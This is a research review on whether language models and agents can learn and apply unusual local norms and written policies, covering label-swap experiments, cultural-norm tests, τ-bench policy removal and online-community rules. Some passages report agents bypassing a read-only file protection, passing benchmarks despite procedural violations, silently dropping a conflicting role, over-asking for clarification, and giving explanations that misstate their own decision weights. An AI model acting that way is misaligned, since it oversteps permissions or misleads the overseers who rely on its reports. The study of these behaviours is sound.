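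Averaged over several tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% when the examples had correct labels to 22.5% when the labels were swapped, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models hardly changed their answers. An ideal learner would have changed easily, because even if each example favoured the swapped labels by only two to one, 32 examples would multiply the odds by more than four billion. The small models must have either given swapped labels effectively no prior probability or made very little use of the labels they saw.

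Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger. Their reasoning is partly circular, because they count every GPT-3 model as small on the grounds that none did better than guessing, although the largest seems to have 175 billion parameters.

Their results on instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, are more relevant to norms. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% with swapped labels, but the instruction-tuned versions never scored below chance. The same tuning made models better at learning meaningless labels, such as "foo" and "bar", raising the smallest PaLM's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. So instruction tuning can make a model better at learning arbitrary rules but worse at learning rules that contradict what it knows. If the same is true of norms, a good score on the arbitrary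 norms in *NormGym* doesn't show that a model will stop knocking when it should.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, partly reversed the damage by training the instruction-tuned models further on 22 sets of classification examples. They replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters and left out the instructions, so the models could infer what a label meant only from the examples.

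In Wei, Hou and colleagues' test with swapped labels, a high score meant that a model followed the swap. Symbol tuning raised scores by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 34.0 points for the 540-billion-parameter model, although the training included no swapped labels. The models returned to at least their level before instruction tuning, but on average they still did not do significantly better than guessing. The smallest model also lost 6.3 points on ordinary tasks with instructions and normal labels. The researchers suggest that tuning can make a small model override prior knowledge it should have kept.

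Later results on small models conflict. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight examples each, and concluded that they cannot learn swapped labels. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do, so it would be zero for any model.

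A more useful measure is how often the answers matched the swapped labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was 52% and 53% on two sets of film reviews, about the same as guessing. The examples disrupted its usual answers but did not get it to adopt the new rule. However, the disruption was still growing at eight examples, a quarter of the number in the 2023 experiments, and the prompt also contained an ordinary instruction to classify the review's sentiment. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including two with little more than a billion parameters, learned consistently swapped labels on tasks such as detecting hate speech. There is probably no fixed size below which models can't do this.

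### How far the results on labels apply to norms

Norms should be easier to override than labels in one respect, because training text contains many accounts of people discovering that manners differ elsewhere, while the meaning of "positive" hardly varies. A model should therefore assign a higher prior probability to a home where nobody knocks than to a labeling scheme where "negative" means good.

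Evidence for a norm is usually worse than the evidence in a label experiment, though. Every example in a label experiment comes with an explicit answer, while a newcomer has to interpret silences and frowns, and much of what it sees fits both the local norm and the general one. Post-training also teaches models how to behave, not only what words mean, so a model may resist a norm that conflicts with that training. Mislabelling a film review harms nobody, so label experiments can't show whether a model declines to follow the right rules. They also lack a similar setting where the usual meaning still holds, so they can't detect when a model applies a rule too widely.

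The percentages from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how a current agent would treat an unusual norm. The method of giving models evidence that contradicts their prior still applies, as does the warning that learning an arbitrary rule and overriding a familiar one are different abilities.

### Breaking habits from training

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can follow instructions that go against their post-training. The 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, cover eight kinds of unusual request. One asks for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Others ask for code without comments, sentences with a set number of typing errors, or ten answers of which exactly five are correct.

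In one kind of test, the question has a flaw that the model should point out, but there is no unusual instruction. For example, one factory workshop assembles 36 televisions a day and another assembles 40. The model must choose their total for 20 days from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519, but the correct answer is 1,520.

| Model, English questions | All eight kinds | Unusual formats | Flawed questions |
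|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67.2 | 47.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 54.2 | 57.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 40.3 | 21.7 | 34.8 |

The Qwen3 results suggest that reasoning helps a model break a habit but not object to a flawed question. The reasoning version did far better than the non-reasoning version on unusual formats and far worse on flawed questions. The smaller Qwen3 30B shows the same pattern, and so do both models in Chinese. The two versions also differ in post-training, so reasoning may not fully explain the results.

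These scores don't show whether a model overlooked an instruction, reverted to a habit or declined to follow it. gpt-oss-120b scored 71.7% on unusual formats but 32.6% when it had to give some wrong answers on purpose. It may have avoided stating falsehoods, or it may have lost count.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) provides more direct evidence of habit. It tested reasoning models on slightly altered versions of well-known puzzles, and found that they could understand the new conditions and still fall back on the familiar solution. When the prompt stated that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic problem about moving discs between pegs, the model took the statement for a typo. That inference can be sensible if typos are more common than altered puzzles. A robot could similarly conclude that a nurse who tells it not to knock has misspoken.

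All these models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may have less trouble with stated rules, as Kim and colleagues' 2026 tests of reversed holiday rules suggest.

### Country, value and rule

Other tests vary how much a model is told about the local norm. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party, and the model must say whether this was acceptable by answering yes, no or neutral.

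One version of the prompt names only the country, here Egypt. Another adds a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort. A third gives the rule itself, which is to leave a little food on the plate. The best models were right 51–56% of the time with the country and 59–63% with the country and value. With the rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6%, Mistral 7B 81.8% and people 95.6%. When given the country and value, people from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6% on stories from their own countries, but there were only 12 stories per country.

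The neutral stories come closest to testing whether a model applies a rule too widely, because the rule has no bearing on what the character did. Even when given the rule, five of the best models averaged only 42% on these stories. But some of their errors may be reasonable answers. In one story, the rule is about complimenting the food, and Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly. Most people would call sharing lunch acceptable, but "yes" counts as wrong.

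*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer open models on 9,261 scenarios based on the same source of norms. The models wrote advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether it matched the documented norm. The table gives the percentage of responses they judged to match.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
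| Situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Only 3,495 scenarios came with a value. On those, adding the value to the country raised the scores by 8.4 to 13.0 points.

Naming the country helped even when the prompt already stated the norm, and almost all of this gain came from norms that contradicted the model's usual answer. Outside the English-speaking countries, models followed such norms 61–67% of the time when the prompt omitted the country and 88–92% when it included it. Naming where an unusual rule comes from apparently makes the rule more credible to the model. Likewise, a robot might follow a rule against knocking more readily if someone tells it which home has that rule.

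Arif and colleagues also had the models choose between two options. When told only the country, the models chose correctly 76–87% of the time, well above their scores for written advice. The researchers conclude that models recognise norms far more often than they act on them. But some of those correct choices could be lucky guesses. If the three models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, and so were right half the time, they knew it in about 51%, 67% and 75% of scenarios. These figures are close to their scores for written advice, so the gap between knowing and acting may be small here.

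### When the stated rule is false

The last row of the table shows that the models usually accepted false norms stated in the prompt, even when they had answered correctly given only the country. This is the opposite problem to relying on habit. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The prompt states that people there open gifts immediately, but the documented norm is to open them later.

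Arif and colleagues tested whether the models still had the correct knowledge by blocking the network connections that carry information from the words of the false norm to the answer. In scenarios that Llama had answered correctly with only the country as context, this raised its share of correct answers from 25.5% to 88.9%, which shows that the false norm had overridden the knowledge but not erased it.

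How often the models resisted a false norm depended heavily on how the prompt presented it. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, they resisted only 5.0–7.5% of the time. When the user expressed doubt about it, Llama resisted 43.2% of the time and Qwen 91.0%.

Deferring to a guide may be reasonable, since these models gave the documented answer in only 58–75% of scenarios when given just the country, and a published guide would normally be more reliable than that. A norm such as "gifts are opened immediately" could also be false of Indonesia in general but true of a particular household, and a newcomer to that household should follow it. It is harder to defend how rarely the models expressed doubt about the false norm, which they did in only 4.7–14.0% of the answers that did not match the documented one.

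Further training on examples with false norms raised resistance to 85–93%, including for countries not in the training data. But the models then followed true norms 5 to 7 points less often and were less likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario. They could also resist an unusual rule in a company handbook, because a real local norm may look just like a mistaken claim about the general one.

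### How widely a new rule applies

A newcomer that accepts an unusual rule still has to decide whom it covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020), in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, studied how 480 adults make this decision. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers from one group as rule-breakers, and judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule too.

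The rule might forbid ribbons for everyone or only for that group. If it covers everyone, four violators picked at random would probably include members of both groups, unless one group is much larger. If hypothesis $h$ covers a share $s(h)$ of the ribbon-wearers, the probability of $n$ such violations is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{s(h)}\right)^n$$

When the violators' group makes up a fifth of the island, four violations favour the narrow rule by $5^4$, or 625 to 1.

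| Violators' group as a share of the island | Evidence for the narrow rule | Participants who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

People updated in the right direction, but they were much readier to infer a broad rule than an ideal learner with no initial preference would be. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior favouring broad rules, but no single prior fits all three results. If the percentages reflect the average participant's belief, the prior would have to favour a broad rule by about 2 to 1 on the island with the 80% group, 10 to 1 with the 50% group and 240 to 1 with the 20% group. People seem to have given group size less weight than it has in the formula, perhaps because they did not think of the violators as a random sample.

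In a care home, a robot might see four night staff members rebuked for using the front door. If night staff are only a fifth of the people who use that door, the rule probably covers just them. But a robot with a strong prior for broad rules would warn visitors away from the door too.

An agent can also apply a local rule in the wrong place. *The Memory Trap* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens when an agent keeps notes. The agent may write a note that is too broad, such as "residents don't like knocking", without naming the home. If one visit in ten is to the home with open doors, an agent that follows this note exactly will behave wrongly on the other nine. Or the agent may write an accurate note and then apply it in a different home. Reading the notes as well as watching the agent shows which error it made.

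Recent models make errors of this kind with users' personal preferences. In *PairPref* (2026), Claude Opus 5 used a remembered preference in 76.4% of multiple-choice questions where it was relevant and 11.5% of those where it was not. When the model wrote answers to pairs of questions, with the preference relevant to only one question in each pair, it used the preference in both answers 88.7% of the time. So the model could often tell where a preference belonged and still applied it elsewhere. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that models that followed instructions better applied preferences more often, whether or not the preferences were appropriate, possibly because the models treated each preference as an order.

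Models may be more careful with norms than with preferences, because nobody enforces a preference. They can also apply a rule too narrowly. The assistant that learned to be selfish with dollars but went back to altruism with medicine may have done so, though many people would want it to be altruistic there.

### Asking about an odd rule

When a local rule looks strange, the robot could ask about it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this when instructions contradict each other, for example by requiring an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were good at detecting such conflicts when the researchers asked about them. When told to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o replied without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned it in 45% and asked for clarification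 in 36%.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap in five small and mid-sized models that were given two opposing roles with equal authority, such as representing both the buyer and the seller. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of direct checks but stated it in only 22% of task answers. In 45% of the answers, they followed one role and dropped the other.

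Both experiments put the two sides of the conflict in the prompt. With an unusual local norm, the prompt may contain only the local rule, and the model has to recall the general norm. Models may flag that kind of conflict even less often, as their failure to flag false cultural norms suggests.

Models told to ask for clarification usually do, but they also ask when they don't need to. When He and colleagues added an instruction to look for conflicts and request clarification, GPT-4o asked about 96% of the contradictory instructions and 40% of those without a contradiction. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 84% and 22%. A care robot could reasonably ask once whether residents mind it coming in without knocking, and whether the same goes for the bathrooms. But the staff would probably tell it to stop asking if it also questioned two out of every five ordinary requests.

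## Tests with and without an organisation's written policy

A care home can reduce some of this guesswork for its robot by writing its rules in a handbook. Researchers can also measure the robot's prior knowledge by comparing its scores on the same tasks with and without the handbook. Anything the robot gets right without the handbook must come from prior knowledge, guessing or another source of information. The drop in its score without the handbook measures how much the handbook helped.

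A small drop can be misleading, though, because a robot loses little without the handbook if it already knows most of the rules or if it can't use a handbook at all. The scores themselves usually distinguish the two cases, since only the robot that knows the rules will score well, with or without the handbook.

### Removing the policy in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provided the first clear test of this kind with AI agents. A language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. The agent talks to the customer and uses software tools to look up and change records. It passes if its replies contain any information the customer needed and the final database matches the expected one. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent's instructions normally contain the company's policy, but the researchers removed it for this test.

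| Model and setting | With the policy | Without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retail | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o, airline | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5, retail | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5, airline | 10.8% | 9.6% |

Without the written policy, GPT-4o lost about 7% of its retail score and two thirds of its airline score. Yao and colleagues explain that the retail rules are simple and close to common sense, while the airline rules are complex and ad hoc. GPT-3.5's airline score barely fell, but only because it could hardly do the tasks even with the policy.

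One retail rule allows an exchange only after the order has arrived. Anyone who has shopped online would guess that a shop can't exchange a lamp the customer hasn't received. An agent that guessed wrong could still correct itself, because the exchange tool returns an error for an undelivered order. The tool's description also repeats two other rules from the policy, that the agent may exchange items in an order only once and must ask the customer to confirm. These descriptions probably stayed in place when the policy was removed, so the retail agents still had some of its rules.

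The airline's baggage rule is much harder to guess. It sets the number of free checked bags for each passenger, and every extra bag costs $50.

| Membership | Basic economy | Economy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Silver | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gold | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A silver member who flies economy with three bags should pay $50. General knowledge suggests that airlines often charge for extra bags and treat loyal customers better, but it doesn't supply the number of free bags or the fee. An agent that assumed one free bag would charge $100, and the booking tool would accept the mistake. Each step up in membership adds one free bag, except that gold members in business class get the same number as silver members. An agent that had worked out the rest of the allowances from past bookings could therefore still get that one wrong. Without the written policy, an agent would need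 to see a booking for nearly every combination of membership level and cabin class.

The airline and retail tasks differ in other ways too. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a later version of the benchmark test whether the agent avoids a forbidden change, compared with only 7 of the 114 retail tasks, so an agent that knows no prohibitions has far fewer chances to fail on the retail tasks. The retail tools also check more of what the agent enters. The contrast between common sense and ad hoc rules therefore probably explains only part of the difference in results. A cleaner experiment would be to ask people who had never seen the policy to guess each rule, then remove the rules one at a time and compare the drop in the agent's score with how often people had guessed that rule correctly.

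### Violations that the score misses

Scoring an agent by comparing databases can make its prior knowledge look better than it is. Both companies require the agent to describe a change and get a clear "yes" before making it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without asking and still pass, because the database would end up the same.

*Beyond Task Completion* calls such results "corrupt success". Its audit of τ-bench found procedural violations in 27–78% of the reported successes, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). An agent without the policy would presumably break more of the rules that the score doesn't measure. Suppose that 30% of GPT-4o's retail successes with the policy included a violation, and 60% of those without it. It would then succeed without a violation in 42.8% of tasks with the policy and 22.7% without the policy,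 a gap of 20 points instead of 4.4.

### Later versions and similar tests

Agents have improved greatly on these tasks since 2024. Sierra, which developed the benchmark, reported in 2026 that leading models routinely passed more than 80% of the tasks in airline, retail and telecom, a domain that *τ²-Bench* (2025) had added. In a banking version released in March 2026, the agent also had to find the rules in a large collection of documents, and GPT-5.2 passed only 25.5% of the tasks. The best score rose only to about 40% when the agent was given the relevant documents, so finding the rules was not the main difficulty. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, according to ZenML.

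None of the later versions appears to have repeated the removal test. *τ²-Bench* came closest by rewriting its telecom policy to spell out the steps for each kind of task, which unexpectedly lowered the scores of both models in one setting. The retail and airline policies have been public since 2024, so a recent model's pretraining data may include them. If the original test were repeated now, a good score without the policy could come from having memorised this particular airline's rules.

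Training can put a company's rules into a model's weights. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a policy and then replaced its text with a short identifier, which shortened the input by up to 97.3%. Such a model would perform nearly as well without the policy text, even if the rules were strange.

Tests in other settings also show large gains from written rules. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), gpt-oss-120b completed 46.2% of 26 business tasks with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. However, some of these policies were warnings about unreliable software, which contain no information about norms.

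*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison by testing the same 100 cases with and without a single written rule. Without the rule, three coding agents bypassed the protection on a read-only file in 87–94% of cases, perhaps because they mistook the protection for a fault. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 cases.

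Agents also have to read the policy for it to help. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests healthcare paperwork, agents opened on average only 29.3% of the policies their tasks required. When agents don't open a policy they have been given, the test partly measures how they perform without it.

### GuideBench and the rules of online shops

Diao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDEBENCH*, removed the guidelines from 1,272 questions about business tasks, such as deciding whether two listings show the same product. GPT-4o answered 86.48% correctly with the guidelines and 80.90% without them.

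| Category | With guidelines | Without guidelines | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 82.76% | 68.97% | 8 of 58 |
| Price matching | 84.84% | 74.66% | 45 of 442 |
| Maths | 13.46% | 7.69% | 3 of 52 |
| Agent chatting | 100% | 95.56% | 8 of 180 |
| Audit algorithm | 96.52% | 94.78% | 4 of 230 |
| Text relevance | 81.25% | 80.21% | 2 of 192 |
| Hallucination detection | 94.92% | 94.07% | 1 of 118 |

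Price matching accounts for 45 of the 71 answers that GPT-4o lost. This makes sense, because each shop can decide for itself what counts as the same product. The loss in maths was small because those questions involve combining discount coupons, and GPT-4o got most of them wrong even when it was given the rules.

Diao and colleagues conclude that guidelines play a pivotal role, but their results suggest that models hardly needed them for most of the questions. This is partly because three categories are multiple-choice and the others ask for short answers, so a model can often be right without knowing the rule. Language models also wrote most of the rules, situations and answer options, which probably made the rules easier for another language model to guess than a real company's would be. The questions are mainly in Chinese, and none requires the model to act. A harder version of the test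 would keep only questions where the guideline and common sense give different answers.

### Comparing how a model and an organisation weigh facts

Two decision-makers can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, therefore compared how much weight language models and organisations gave to the same facts. For each decision-maker, they fitted a logistic regression to its past decisions:

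$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i C_i$$

Here $C_i$ is a fact about the case and $\beta_i$ is the weight it seems to carry. They then measured the similarity between the organisation's list of weights and the model's:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\beta_{\text{org}}\cdot\beta_{\text{model}}}{\|\beta_{\text{org}}\|\,\|\beta_{\text{model}}\|}$$

A score of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Suppose a court gives a weight of 3 to long delays and 4 to the lack of a lawyer. A model with weights of 4 and 3 would score 0.96. A model with weights of 4 and −3, which treats the lack of a lawyer as a sign that the trial was fair, would score 0.

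The first study used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. Ten models judged the cases from profiles based on 45 yes-or-no facts. When the models had no guidance, their similarity to the court ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted a model's similarity, so an organisation can't assume that a more expensive model will match its priorities. GPT-5.4-mini had also extracted the facts from the judgments, which may have helped its score if it interpreted them the same way when judging the cases.

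Weller and Barkett then told the models which facts had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in the court's past decisions. GPT-5.4-nano's similarity to the court rose to about 0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from −0.057 to about 0.63. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.2 had also started near zero, but neither improved significantly. Models that already resembled the court hardly changed. Showing models how their own weights differed from the court's helped Claude Haiku 4.5 but reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's similarity from 0.842 to about 0.50.

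These scores describe only part of how the court decides. The regression can't represent facts that matter only in combination, and it predicted the court's decisions only moderately well.

### When models resist past practice

The second study used 1,000 German consumer credit decisions. A regression on the bank's decisions gave a weight of 0.16 to the applicant's sex and marital status and 0.13 to whether they were a foreign worker, about as much as it gave to housing or length of employment. Five models started with average weights of 0.08 and 0.11 on these two attributes.

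When the models were given the bank's weighting of each fact, their own weights moved closer to the bank's for ordinary financial facts. The average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the weight on the length of the loan rose from 0.06 to 0.18. But the weight on sex and marital status stayed about the same, and the weight on foreign-worker status fell for four of the five models and rose for none.

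The models were poor at the task in general, so this result may not show principled resistance to discrimination. On a balanced set of 600 cases, they agreed with the bank 44–54% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Even after they were told the bank's policy, no model's similarity exceeded 0.21. They may have learned which facts mattered to the bank without learning which answers counted in an applicant's favour. Weller and Barkett leave open whether the models resisted because the policy was discriminatory or because they have trouble adopting any unfamiliar policy. Testing whether the models would adopt a harmless but unusual policy, such as favouring applicants with a landline, would help distinguish these explanations.

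Whether a model errs by departing from past practice depends on the practice. If a court has consistently treated long delays as serious, a model that ignores them is misapplying the court's standards. If a bank's officers marked down foreign workers, copying them could break the law and the bank's present policy. Past decisions also show only what people did, which may include habits that the organisation never required or that it tried to stop. A care home's records might show that staff answered some residents' bells faster than others, but a robot that learned this pattern would not have learned a norm.

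An agent should still follow harmless practices that it finds odd, and it should say when it declines to follow part of a policy, because the bank may otherwise believe that it is applying the whole policy. The models' own accounts of their decisions were unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although its decisions gave the attribute little weight.

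### Several policies at once

An agent that handles each rule correctly in isolation can still fail when one request involves several rules. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced COPAL, a test based on 30 invented companies with 882 rules. For example, a company's chatbot may describe products but may not give personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks which lunch to choose, the chatbot should describe the options without recommending one for the customer's condition.

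Nine models made errors on 33.1% of requests that combined requirements, ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Five of the models had error rates of only 2.4–4.2% when tested on the same requirements separately. Combined requests included about 2.6 requirements on average, so independent errors would produce error rates of roughly 6–10%. The models must therefore have had particular trouble with the combination. They often satisfied one requirement at the expense of another, for instance by giving out information before making a required check.

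The researchers designed the requests to expose these failures, so the 33.1% does not estimate the error rate in everyday use. When a model was simply asked to write test requests from the company's rules, two of the models had an error rate of 4.0%, compared with 31.9% using the full method. However, the automatic judge missed 30.4% of the errors that people found in a sample, and combined requests are common in practice. Of 1,000 real chatbot conversations that Liu and colleagues examined, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and these were about three times as likely to contain an error.

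### Facts the agent can't see

A complete policy is of limited use when the agent doesn't know the facts needed to apply it. PhantomPolicy, a test from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), includes a case in which a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", contains staffing plans that only HR and management may see, but nothing in the folder listing indicates this.

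Without the company's general rules in the prompt, five models committed a violation in 286 of 300 risky cases. With the rules in the prompt but the restricted files still unmarked, they did so in 122. The drop varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 54 violations in 60 cases to 15, while GPT-5.4 nano went only from 59 to 51.

This is effectively another removal test, on much newer models than GPT-4o. The models' prior knowledge gave them almost no protection, but the prompt had told them to be fast and not to ask unnecessary questions. Some of the rules were also fairly close to general norms, such as not sending an internal financial report to an outside partner. The written rules may have prompted the models to use knowledge they already had, as with the general reminders in the simulated street and kitchen scenes.

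The rules may also have made the models more cautious about everything. Wu and Gong included 60 safe tasks, but counted only violations on them, not needless refusals.

Agents sometimes act even when they are missing important information. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) hid one decisive record in each of 43 cases. Three agents became much less likely to act, but still acted in 46.5–53.5% of the runs. A care robot in the same position might hand out a meal without having seen the resident's allergy record.

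### Policies with more than one reading

Sometimes the policy doesn't settle what the agent should do. The airline in τ-bench doesn't let passengers change basic economy flights, but it lets anyone pay for a better cabin, and passengers in better cabins can change their flights. The policy doesn't state whether a passenger may upgrade and then change the flight, so an agent could defend either allowing or refusing this from the text.

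*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that ambiguities like this affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*. The benchmark accepted only one reading and scored any other as the agent's mistake. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of runs on the affected tasks, compared with 64.5% on the rest. On one affected task, three models failed all twelve runs because they read a compensation rule more strictly than the person who wrote the expected answer. The retail domain also had ambiguities, but they affected none of its 114 tasks because the tools blocked the disputed actions.

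Sierra has since corrected many of the original tasks. Cao found that the corrections covered all seven affected tasks but left the policy's wording unchanged. The corrections allow the manoeuvre in one task that depends on the upgrade question and forbid it in another.

Ambiguity also distorts the removal test by lowering the score of an agent that has the policy and reads it reasonably, which makes the policy seem to add less than it does. The accepted reading is in effect a local norm that only the annotator knows. A few past cases could teach it to an agent. For example, a record of staff refusing to change a flight after an upgrade would show how the airline interprets its rule.

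In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), the agent has to write a shop's policy from approved case transcripts, old emails and other company records. Some records contradict one another, and a few rules appear in none of the records, so the agent can learn those rules only by asking the manager.

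## Studies of online communities with their own rules

Many online communities publish their rules along with a long record of how members have applied them. Researchers can use these records to test models on norms that were not designed for an experiment, unlike the invented words in Wynn and colleagues' staged debates. A newcomer can read the rules but has to work out from past decisions what they mean in practice.

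These communities also give everyday words their own meanings. On Wikipedia, a neutral article represents the significant views on a topic fairly and in proportion, so a neutral sentence may report that somebody insulted a president. A language model has learned a general meaning of "neutral" from many other contexts, and that meaning is its prior for Wikipedia's norm.

### Norms that subreddits share and norms they don't

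Reddit is divided into discussion communities called subreddits, whose moderators can remove comments. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 subreddits removed over ten months. They trained a classifier for each subreddit to predict which comments its moderators would remove, then used all 100 classifiers to estimate which subreddits would have removed each comment. Three people read samples of the comments and described the norms those comments broke.

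Eight norms held in almost all the subreddits studied, including norms against personal attacks, racist abuse and links to pornography. Another 21 held within groups of subreddits, and 15 were each specific to one subreddit. For example, moderators of r/askscience removed explanations based on half-remembered high-school science.

A language model could probably guess most of the eight shared norms, but some of the local ones contradict ordinary manners. Several groups of subreddits removed comments that only thanked someone or acknowledged a good point, apparently because they add little for other readers. Moderators of r/AskReddit removed comments that used Wikipedia links as sources, although no written rule forbade this. Even a shared norm could differ between subreddits. Most removed hostile comments about Donald Trump's politics, but some removed the comments for him and others removed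 those against him. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) notes that some subreddits also explicitly allow what the shared norms forbid, such as vulgar comments.

The list of local norms is less certain than the list of shared ones because it depends on the classifiers' predictions, which were only moderately accurate (an average F1 score of 71.4%, a measure that balances catching removals against false alarms). Some of the odder entries, such as a norm against excessive hedging, may reflect wording patterns the classifiers picked up rather than rules that moderators enforced. The method also misses any norm that nobody broke during the ten months.

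### Detecting bias by Wikipedia's standard

*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Three models labelled 300 sentences as biased or neutral. Half were sentences that editors had changed for being biased, and half were the editors' corrected versions. Each prompt contained a minimal definition of neutrality, Wikipedia's policy, or the policy plus a description of the kinds of biased language in the test. The study used each version both without examples and with ten labelled sentences on the same topic, for six kinds of prompt in total. The table gives accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

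| Prompt | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mistral Medium | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal definition | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| Minimal definition, ten examples | 56% | 61% | 61% |
| Policy | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| Policy, ten examples | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| Policy and kinds of bias | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Policy and kinds of bias, ten examples | 57% | 58% | 60% |

Neither the policy nor the examples made a statistically significant difference for any model. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning didn't help either.

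Whichever prompt they received, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled too many sentences biased, Mistral Medium labelled too many neutral, and GPT-4's errors were balanced. Adding examples reduced the share of sentences that ChatGPT 3.5 labelled biased from 83% to 59%, but hardly changed its accuracy. It seems to have learned from the examples how often to answer "biased", but not which sentences were biased.

All three models relied heavily on strongly subjective words. This worked for a sentence that praised a novel's "brilliant demonstration" of an idea. It failed for a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, which GPT-4 mistook for an opinion stated as fact. "Hypocrite" is a loaded word by the general idea of neutrality, but under Wikipedia's norm it matters whether the article is making the accusation or reporting it.

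Some of the errors may be due to the test rather than the models. Each label records one editor's decision about a sentence, and the models saw that sentence without the rest of the article. An editor who fixes one word may leave another problem in place. For example, one editor kept the word "gimmick" in a corrected sentence about a wrestler, and GPT-4 later removed it. A model that called the corrected sentence biased would be marked wrong, even though the policy arguably supports that answer.

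### Rewriting biased sentences

Ashkinaze and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions. Two had it criticise the sentence before rewriting it, and two told it to change only what was necessary.

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed matched the editors' deletions. It changed about 14 words per sentence, not counting very common ones, while editors changed about four. Editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it deleted. In one case, an editor fixed a sentence by deleting "unfortunately", while GPT-4 rewrote much of it. When used without the criticism step, the instruction to make only necessary changes raised the share of GPT-4's deletions that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but GPT-4 also caught fewer of the words that the editors had deleted.

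The researchers showed 147 people in the United States pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. Participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. They also found it more fluent in 57% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the instructions, which may have influenced their judgements of neutrality.

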